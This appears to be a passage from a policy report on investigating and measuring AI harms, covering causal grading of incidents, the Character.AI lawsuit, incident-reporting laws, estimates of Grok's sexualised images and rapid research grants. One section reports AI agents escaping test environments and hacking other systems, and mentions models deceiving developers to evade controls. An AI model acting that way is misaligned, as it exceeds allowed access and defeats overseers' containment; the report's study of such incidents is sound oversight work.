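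News organisations nevertheless report incident counts as trends. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited a 50% annual rise in reports of AI incidents from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that the potential for harm had become clearer. The OECD notes on its own page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but neither figure measures danger. Abraham and colleagues describe how a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline reported this as the finding of a "study".

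### What a collection of cases can do

A single well-documented case proves that something is possible. If a company says that its agent cannot delete customers' files without permission, one authenticated log of the agent doing so disproves the claim, even if such deletions are rare.

Cases also show how harm comes about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. They range from deliberate misuse to "integration harm", in which nothing malfunctions but using the system in that setting causes damage. Knowing the mechanism helps a regulator choose a suitable remedy. Better security, for example, does not prevent integration harm. The incidents are better evidence of which mechanisms exist than of how common each one is, because the relative frequencies depend on what newspapers cover.

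Finally, cases suggest hypotheses and change p. Suppose a regulator starts with a 0.1 probability that a chatbot feature causes a certain harm, then receives a case report that is three times as likely if the feature causes the harm as if it doesn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so p becomes 0.25, which is above the 0.167 threshold in the earlier example. If newspapers would have found such a story either way, the report should barely change p. A careful investigation helps her tell these two situations apart.

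### Investigating one case

Investigators first need to preserve the evidence, because it disappears quickly. They need the full conversation or action log, the exact model version, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, anything the system had remembered about the user, and any safety warnings it triggered. A user's phone or account export may supply the conversation the same day, but usually only the company has the rest. Recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do, lets others confirm later that the copy is intact. The product's name isn't enough to identify the version, because a system can change substantially and keep its brand, as Atherton and McGregor warn.

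The next step is to build a timeline that combines events within the product with outside events, such as a change of medication, a bereavement or trouble at school. It should record both when each event happened and when someone first reported it. The two dates were an average of 170 days apart in the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied.

The investigator then tries to reproduce the system's behaviour by replaying the same inputs on the same version. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so a single replay is weak evidence. If a harmful reply occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, there is a 74% chance that 300 replays will all miss it, yet a product with a million such conversations a week would produce about 1,000 harmful replies. Finding none in 300 replays shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%. Replays should also include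 the whole conversation up to that point, because a model's safeguards can weaken over a long exchange.

Listing other explanations is the step most likely to change the conclusion. The timing of a harm is especially misleading when a product is popular. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot every week and it had no effect on them, about 270 would still die by suicide in an average week, and some of them would have talked to it about their distress.

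The investigator can then grade the evidence that the AI system caused the harm. Drug-safety specialists make the same kind of judgment when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and many use the WHO-UMC scale, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The right-hand column of this table adapts the scale's six categories to AI.

| Category | Suspected drug reaction | AI incident |
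|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits; disease and other drugs cannot explain it; the patient improves plausibly when the drug stops; the reaction is specific and recognised; it returns on re-exposure, if tested | Authenticated logs show the system's action leading directly to the harm, and nothing else can explain it |
| Probable | Timing is reasonable; other causes are unlikely; the patient improves when the drug stops | Logs and timing fit, other causes are unlikely, and the harm eases when use stops |
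| Possible | Timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain it | Logs and timing fit, but other causes could also explain the harm |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | The harm began before the use, or other causes explain it well |
| Conditional | More data are needed, or are under examination | The company or another party holds records that could still settle the question |
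| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it | The logs or model version no longer exist |

The scale suits some AI harms better than others. When an agent deletes a company's files, investigators can find the command in the log and replay the session to see whether the same model issues it again. Cases of psychological harm are seldom rated above "probable", because nobody can ethically expose a vulnerable person to the same conversation again.

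### A death in litigation

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, along with its founders and Google, in federal court. Her complaint and the court's rulings are public.

The complaint alleges that he started using Character.AI in April 2023, grew attached to a chatbot character and became withdrawn. It also says that a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder late that year, that his parents took his phone away after trouble at school, and that he exchanged messages with the character moments before he died. The companies contested the suit. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of it to proceed, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be enough if they were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle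 this and several other families' cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Under Atherton and McGregor's editorial rules, wrongdoing remains an allegation after a settlement without an admission, and researchers should follow the same rule.

Grading each link in the causal chain separately helps. The company's server records could show, perhaps with certainty, whether the character sent the messages that the complaint reproduces. Whether the conversations worsened his mental state is much harder to establish. The alleged timing fits, but the diagnosed conditions and the trouble at school could also explain a decline. Any change after he stops using the companion is also uninformative here. A patient's recovery after stopping a drug is evidence that the drug was doing harm, but a boy who loses access to a companion he is attached to may feel worse whether or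 not it had been harming him.

On the public record, "possible" is the highest defensible grade for the chatbot's contribution to the death, and that grade depends on the complaint's account of the timing. It could rise to "probable" if medical records showed that he had no difficulties before April 2023 and logs showed that his mood fell after particular exchanges. Records of similar symptoms before he opened an account would lower it. Much of this evidence may never become public now that the case has settled.

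A finding of "possible" still justifies a regulator in looking for similar cases and asking the company for its records. It may also justify a reversible measure if the threshold for action is low.

### How long access can take

The inquest into Molly Russell's death shows how slow access to records can delay an investigation. She died in November 2017, and the coroner reached his conclusion in September 2022, nearly five years later. Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner's court data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports. Other things, presumably including the pandemic, also delayed the inquest. But in the previous section's worked example, the regulator could not justify waiting even six months for a perfect study.

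Some of that waiting may also have made the evidence worse, since companies replace systems and delete records. Britain has since created a faster route through the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets a coroner investigating a child's death ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information from online services about the child's use of them. Coroners can use this route for a chatbot only if the Act covers that service.

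### Legal duties to report

Governments can avoid some of this delay by requiring companies to report incidents. The main reporting requirements are recent, and one is not yet working.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Tied to the high-risk rules, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
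| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies since January 2026 |

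The EU's rules for high-risk AI, used in areas such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on new dates in May 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting deadlines will apply to very few systems until the new dates. The postponement also delays a useful rule on evidence, which requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

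Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Reasonable likelihood corresponds roughly to "probable" on the WHO-UMC scale. The provider can also send an incomplete first report. These rules are a sensible way to save time, because the provider reports while it is still investigating, but they leave the provider to judge the likelihood.

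Many harms fall outside all three duties. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one event, and a few specific losses of control or security, so the death of one chatbot user would not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish individual reports. Outside researchers may therefore learn nothing from them.

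### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

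Incidents like these should be among the easiest to investigate, because the agent's actions leave logs, investigators can rebuild the software environment, and no human decision comes between the agent's action and the damage. A company with the full record could often rate the causal link "certain" within days.

An outsider has much less evidence. She can read the company's disclosure, and the owners of the systems that were broken into may share their own logs, which are valuable because the developer did not write them. She normally cannot see the agent's complete transcript, its instructions or the configuration meant to contain it. If the model is unreleased, she cannot replay the episode. She also does not know how many test runs ended without an escape, so she cannot calculate an escape rate, and she cannot tell whether there were other escapes that the company missed or chose not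 to disclose.

Disclosing failures also makes a company look more dangerous than a competitor that stays silent. McGregor observes that the same records are useful to both safety engineers and lawyers suing the company, which makes accidents and malfunctions politically difficult to share.

It is unclear whether the law would have required either disclosure. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts such tests, The Next Web reported. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply to an agent inside someone else's computer system. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke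 that behaviour.

An independent investigator could test most of a company's account of an incident with only the transcript, the containment settings, supervised use of the same model version and the number of comparable runs. The company already has all four and could provide them within a week if it keeps them from the first day.

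## Measuring how common a harm is within days

To learn how common a harm is, researchers have to measure its prevalence, the share of people, uses or outputs it affects. They cannot work this out from a single incident, however well investigated, or from incident databases. When a harm leaves public traces, a small team can measure its prevalence in about two weeks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, did this in January 2026 for sexualised images from the chatbot Grok.

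### Sampling Grok's images

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI owned the social network X, where its chatbot Grok had an account. Users could ask Grok to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children in real photos surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

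The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and had a language model label them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting table, in which 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) are sexualised, including 101 of likely children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of Grok's images, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of likely children.

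The Center published on 22 January, two weeks after the period it studied ended. It could work quickly because the images were public and came from one account, and because analytics companies already tracked how many there were.

With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on the 65% figure is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate is this precise even though the sample covers only 0.4% of the images, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of images sampled. The figure for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. Another random sample might have contained 85 or 120, and the 95% range for the total runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. To halve that range, the Center would have needed a sample four times as large.

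These margins assume that every image Grok posted had the same chance of selection. That stops being true once X starts deleting posts, so collecting the data quickly made this estimate more reliable. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that by 15 January only 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X. A team that started collecting that day would have found about 29 of the 101 and estimated a total of about 7,000 instead of about 23,000.

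### When the classifier makes mistakes

The margin of error does not cover mistakes by the classifier, the model that labels the images. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly leaves alone. The images it flags are a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

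Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.8% for both categories, and that nobody checked its work.

| | All sexualised images | Sexualised images of likely children |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
| False flags among them | About 13 | About 40 |
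| True cases missed | About 680 | About 3 |
| Total before correction | 3.00 million | 23,300 |
| Total after correction | 3.16 million | 14,900 |

The same error rates raise the large figure by 5% and cut the small one by more than a third. Nearly all the images in the sample show no sexualised child, so even a tiny false positive rate produces many false flags relative to the number of true cases. With a specificity of 99.5%, the classifier would flag about 100 images in the sample even if none showed a sexualised child.

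The Center guarded against this by having people review the images that the model had flagged as likely showing a child, to confirm that the person clearly appeared to be under 18, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The 101 images are probably those that passed this review, in which case the correction in the table does not apply to the published figure. The remaining errors probably make that figure too low. Reviewers never saw the images of children that the model missed, and if it caught only 70% of all such images, the true total would be about 33,000. The rule that the person must clearly look under 18 also leaves out many older teenagers.

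*Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, shows how much a hand check can matter. Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, and a model classified 2% of them, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under. A hand check of those 400 found 30 images of girls or very young women in revealing clothes. The other 370 were not all mistakes, since the model was classifying age, not clothing. But reporting the 2% as the share of sexualised images of minors would have overstated it more than tenfold.

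It is less clear whether anyone checked the 12,995. A spokesperson for the Center told South West Londoner that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", but accounts of the method in The Star and elsewhere mention manual review only for the images of children. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and reports an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

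A model with an F1 score of 95% could be flagging too many images or too few. If the model caught every sexualised image but about 9.5% of its flags were wrong, the true total would be 2.7 million. If all its flags were right but it missed 9.5% of the cases, the total would be 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, and it assumes that the images used to test the model resembled those in the sample. "About three million" is a fair summary, but the published total, given to seven digits, is more precise than the method supports.

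### Why the Times counted 1.8 million

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women, a figure the article calls conservative. Applying that share to 4.4 million posts over nine days gives 1.8 million posts with such images.

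The Center's two extra days and slightly larger total account for only about 0.14 million of the 1.2 million gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in what the teams counted. The Times counted only women, while the Center included men and children. The Center also used a broad definition that covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual positions and situations.

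Bouchaud's figures help to separate these causes. In that sample, 53% of the images contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women, so about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%. If the same share of the Center's 65% showed women, about 53% of its images would be sexualised images of women, and the Times's more cautious method would account for the remaining 12-point gap.

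The earliest figure came from a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, which Bloomberg reported on 7 January in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
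| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%; 1.8 million in nine days |
| The Center | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%; 3.0 million in 11 days |

Oh's estimate averages about 160,000 images a day, the Times's 200,000 and the Center's 273,000. These figures agree reasonably well given that the three teams used different definitions, and that agreement is a better reason to trust the scale of the problem than any one margin of error. However, the Times took its total from the analytics company Tweet Binder, and if the Center relied on a similar service, a systematic gap in such data would affect both estimates.

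A team can also repeat a fast measurement after a company changes its product. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The measurement covered only Grok's public account, and the restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

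### Consent and the number of victims

The Center did not look at the prompts, so its roughly three million images include altered photos of real people, pictures of people invented from a text description, and possibly pictures of users who asked for altered images of themselves. But the OECD incident monitor's machine-written entry describes them all as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the Center's range, which starts at about 19,000. The Center's definition also includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

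The Center could have estimated the non-consensual share with a few more days of work. Two people could each have read the request and the original photo behind 400 images chosen at random from the 12,995. At three minutes an image, each person would have spent 20 hours, and the estimate would have had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. They could not have seen permission given privately, and some of the posts would already have disappeared, but they could have separated requests to undress a stranger from requests about the user's own picture.

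Nobody knows how many people the images depict. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. The number of Grok images per person could be very different, since some targets were celebrities and others were ordinary users.

### How regulators used the figures

Most authorities did not wait for a count before opening an investigation. Ofcom (2026) opened its case against X on 12 January, after reports of the images and ten days before the Center published. On 23 January, 35 US state attorneys general demanded action from xAI, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour. The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of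 adding Grok to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The records of a US House hearing on 4 February include the Times article, which gives both large estimates.

A few authenticated images had already brought p, the threshold rule's probability that the harm was real, close to 1. The counts help estimate H, the size of the damage, which matters more when a regulator decides how severe a remedy should be. Oh's rough count, published during the surge, may therefore have been more useful than a better estimate two weeks later.

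Ofcom can also collect its own evidence. Companies must answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time, or face fines. If it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one (Ofcom). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and complaints handling, and had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A faster estimate of the number of images would have done little to shorten the investigation, which had lasted nine months by that point.

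### Harms that only the company can see

The Center could study only what Grok posted in public. Musk said in January that Grok's image generator had made 5.5 billion images in 30 days. If he was right, the 4.6 million images that the Center sampled from were less than 0.1% of the total. Conversations with chatbots are even more private, and normally only the company can count the harmful ones.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the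 shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

At such low shares, false flags matter even more than they did for Grok. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag 0.1% of users, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. For nine in ten flagged users to be true cases, the specificity would have to be above 99.99%, or people would have to check the flags. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly, but did not publish the error rates outsiders need to correct them. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people already in crisis may turn to it.

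A company also chooses which figures to release, when, and under what definitions. OpenAI's November 2025 safety report on GPT-5.1 included new mental-health tests, but these score a model's replies to difficult conversations. They don't estimate how many users are in distress, so they don't update the October figures. Nobody outside the company can check its figures, which also weakens the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues described earlier.

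### Access to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data, such as posts on X, "without undue delay" and in real time where technically possible. Private data falls under separate rules. Researchers at non-profits can qualify, so a group like the Center does not need a university affiliation. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU.

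This route should suit a measurement like the Grok one, but X has resisted outside research. Oliver Marsh of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch writes that X blocked the group's research on non-consensual sexual images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). X also sued the Center in 2023 for collecting data that showed a rise in hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

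Researchers must apply for private data through a national regulator, on the long timetable described earlier, and only those affiliated with a research organisation can apply. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if access would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. Because the research must concern risks in the EU, a researcher could probably check OpenAI's figures only for European users, and perhaps only for conversations that used the search function.

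She would only need to request the weekly number of European users whom OpenAI's classifier flagged, the total number of users, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on a sample labelled by clinicians. She could then correct the company's figure in an afternoon with the formula above, without reading anyone's conversations. If OpenAI has never measured those error rates, it can reply that it has no such data. She would then have to ask for a random sample of conversations and have clinicians label them in a secure facility, which would be slower and far more intrusive.

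## Paying for research quickly: rapid-response grants

Most university researchers have to find a grant before they can start measuring a new AI harm, whereas a non-profit with staff and savings can start on the day it hears of one. *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, usually takes about four months to decide on an application. In the earlier worked example, even a perfect study was worth waiting for only if it took less than 5.6 months, so a four-month decision would leave the researcher about seven weeks to do the work.

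Rapid-response grants can cut the wait for research funding to weeks or days. Funders have used them after disasters and during the COVID-19 pandemic. There is good evidence on which shortcuts save time, but much weaker evidence on whether these grants fund good research.

### How fast funders save time

A short application form saves the most time when few applicants win. Fast Grants, a private fund for COVID-19 research, used a form that took under 30 minutes. It received more than 6,000 applications and made about 260 grants. At half an hour each, the applications took about 3,000 hours in total. Conventional proposals that each took a working week would have required 240,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on failed bids. But short forms give reviewers less information. Germany's main research funder shortened its forms during the pandemic and was not entirely happy with the result, because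 reviewers spent more time looking up what the forms left out.

Funders can also use fewer reviewers. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application. Fast Grants had at least three reviewers for each project it funded, and was willing to back a project that only one or two of them strongly favoured. With fewer reviewers, the outcome depends more on luck and individual prejudice. Finding even three reviewers without conflicts of interest can be hard in a crisis. UKRI staff sometimes had to approach 20 to 30 people to get three reviews, partly because so many experts in the same field were applying for the money. The field of AI harms is small, so a large call for proposals could easily run into the same problem.

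The quickest way to award a grant is to let one staff member decide, as NSF has done for some small grants since 1990. Who gets funded then depends on that person's judgement and on which researchers know whom to contact.

Keeping grants small limits the loss from a bad choice, which makes lighter checks easier to defend. But a small grant may not pay for an adequate study. Detecting a rise in a bad outcome from 2% to 3% takes about 7,600 people across two groups, as calculated earlier. A grant of $200,000 would provide about $26 per person, before paying any salaries. The same money goes much further in studies of material that is already public. The hand check of 400 Grok images described in the previous section would take 40 hours of work, or about $2,000 at $50 an hour.

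Finally, a funder can leave some of the paperwork until later. The UK's AI Safety Institute asked applicants for only an approximate budget, and requested details only from those who reached its final panel. Fast Grants let researchers move money between any plausible COVID-19 uses without asking. However, paying early does not speed up later approvals. Fast Grants funded a number of US drug trials, but very few took place, typically because ethics boards and university offices were slow to approve them.

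Small, short grants may also make researchers work faster once they have the money. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) presented a representative sample of US academics with hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random. Larger and longer grants made the academics care less about speed. Researchers may behave differently with real grants, though, and those who hurry may do less careful work.

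### Small grants at the US National Science Foundation

NSF ran a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) from 1990 to 2006. A researcher talked to a programme officer, the NSF employee who handles grants in a field, and then sent in a proposal of a few pages. The officer could award up to $200,000 for up to two years without consulting outside scientists. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) counts 4,972 awards worth $284 million. That is about $57,000 each, though the paper gives the average as $54,000.

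In 2005 NSF approved 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for proposals that went through peer review. Program officers had usually discussed an idea with the researcher before she submitted it, so much of the selection took place in those conversations, and the approval rate leaves out researchers who did not think to call.

Supporters of small, fast grants often cite Wagner and Alexander's finding that more than 10% of SGER projects led to transformative results. The research company SRI International, which did the evaluation under contract to NSF, interviewed 20 programme managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders (80% replied) and analysed citations and patents. For its case studies, it started with projects that the grant holder or programme officer had described as likely to be transformative. It preferred older awards, because their effects had had time to appear,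 and checked the claims against citations and other documents. One SGER grant, for example, supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through tiny pores, which later grew into an active field.

Wagner and Alexander describe transformative research as going beyond accepted theories, models and methods, and equate the 10% with "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry". That is a demanding standard for one grant in ten, and the article does not give the rule for counting a project as a success. The comparison figure is also weak. A 2007 US National Academies report suggested that about 3% of research projects could be expected to be transformative, but nobody applied SRI's method to ordinary NSF grants to see how many would pass. Wagner and Alexander considered a control group impossible, and they may be right for a programme that had already ended. Without a control group, though,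 they cannot separate the effect of the fast process from the programme officers' skill in choosing people.

The finding also doesn't cover urgent research. SGER funded both untested ideas and work with "severe urgency", such as collecting data after a disaster, but Wagner and Alexander left the urgent awards out of their assessment because those grants had a different purpose. By 2009 NSF had replaced SGER with two programmes, EAGER for exploratory ideas and RAPID for urgent research. Lang (2024) uses the one-in-ten result in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* to argue for spending more on both, but at best the result supports spending more on EAGER.

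The article's evidence on urgent research is modest. Urgent projects were more likely than exploratory ones to give researchers access to something they could not otherwise have obtained, a category that includes perishable data. That is a good reason to fund research on AI harms quickly, since posts disappear and companies replace models. It is unclear how many grants were urgent. Wagner and Alexander put them below 5% of awards in any year, but also count 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title. The programme averaged about 310 awards a year, so hurricane research must have taken much more than 5% of awards for a year or two.

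Two-thirds of SGER grant holders had used their results in an application for a regular grant or planned to, and 73% of those who had applied were successful. The usual success rate was about a quarter, but programme officers had already picked these applicants out, so they would probably have done better than that even without SGER.

NSF staff have never used these powers as much as their leaders hoped. In 2009 the director urged programme officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on EAGER and RAPID. Lang calculates that the two programmes together stayed below 3% of the agency's spending even in 2020, when RAPID paid for a lot of pandemic research. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward its officers for taking risks.

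### A rapid call on AI in schools

In 2023 NSF used RAPID grants for research on AI in schools. NSF's *Rapidly Accelerating Research on Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* invited researchers to email a one-page outline. If a programme officer approved the outline, the researchers could submit a full proposal for up to $200,000 and a project of up to a year. Only NSF staff reviewed the proposals, and there was no deadline, so teams did not have to wait for the next round.

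NSF required applicants to get ethics approval, or an exemption from it, before submitting the full proposal. This prevented the problem Fast Grants had with its trials, but it meant a wait of perhaps one or two months before teams could submit. NSF also required each team to explain how it would keep its study within reasonable limits while the technology changed. Few funders ask this, and it is useful to ask of any study of AI harms.

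The call was only partly about harm. Its suggested topics included building AI tools for classrooms, encouraging interest in AI, using AI to teach AI, and integrating generative AI ethically and responsibly, which came closest to addressing harm. Each team had to post a public briefing paper 12 months after its award and present its results at an online forum. NSF did not ask for a report combining these papers, which were to be posted on separate websites, so it is hard to judge what the money achieved overall. The 12-month deadline was also slow compared with how quickly the products changed. A team that won its award in the autumn of 2023 could publish on time and still describe a chatbot that pupils had stopped using.

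### Fast Grants

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute phone call in March 2020, according to Fortune (2023). At the time, virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on COVID-19. With the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, Cowen and Collison launched the fund about ten days after the call and promised decisions within 48 hours. They expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week.

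a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), the organisers' own account, reports that the first round of grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. The one fully dated case was a little slower than promised. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrics researcher, applied on 6 April 2020, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. That is two weeks from application to payment, whereas an NIH decision alone typically takes 200 to 600 days.

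The fund had twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists, who each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. Across 6,000 applications, that comes to four to eight minutes per application. The founders wanted to spot promising projects rather than rank everyone fairly, and doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions.

By mid-2021 about 356 papers credited Fast Grants. The fund helped a Yale team show that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as swabs. Its largest grant went to the TOGETHER trial, which reported that the antidepressant fluvoxamine cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Edward Mills, who led the trial, told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial.

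The best-known evidence for the fund's success is a survey of its recipients. Thirty-two per cent said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Only 81 people answered, under a third of those who received money. If all recipients had answered, the 64% figure could have been anywhere from about 20% to about 89%.

The survey's main weakness is that it covered only winners and so had no comparison group, which a higher response rate would not fix. The recipients had to guess what would have happened without the grant, and they were answering the people who had paid them. Fast Grants also accepted only researchers already working on COVID-19, so few of them would have been idle without it. The founders concede that most might have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that the fund sped up some important work by perhaps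 six months.

The founders also report that many recipients at leading universities had received little or no other funding when they applied, which gives the 64% figure some support. But the survey cannot show how much more research the fund produced, or whether its quick decisions were better than slower ones would have been. The founders could have learned more by tracking applicants who were narrowly rejected. If those researchers had found other funding and published on the same questions a few months later, the 64% figure would be far too high.

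A lottery would give an even better comparison. If a funder judged 200 applications good enough but could pay for only 100, drawing lots would in effect create a randomised study of its own grants. It would also save time, because reviewers would not have to argue over small differences between good proposals. A slower alternative is blind comparison. For its *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, a study of a British scheme with anonymous two-page applications, Technopolis asked senior academics to compare successful bids with rejected ones, and then the scheme's outputs with those of ordinary grants, without telling them which was which.

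### Outside reviews of the UK's pandemic calls

UKRI commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate its pandemic funding. UKRI first aimed to decide on applications within two weeks, then extended the target to six. At most about 40% of the award holders surveyed got a decision within six weeks, and over a third waited more than ten. About a quarter waited roughly as long as they would have in a normal year. These figures rely on award holders' memories, because UKRI ran much of the scheme by email and spreadsheet and kept no usable record of the dates.

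The 2021 review by Kolarz and colleagues concludes that UKRI sped up its usual procedure without simplifying it much. UKRI kept peer review and panels for most applications but asked people to work faster. Staff described exhaustion and burnout. Several foreign funders reduced peer review or skipped it for small, urgent awards. The review found that funders that relied on peer review mostly took months.

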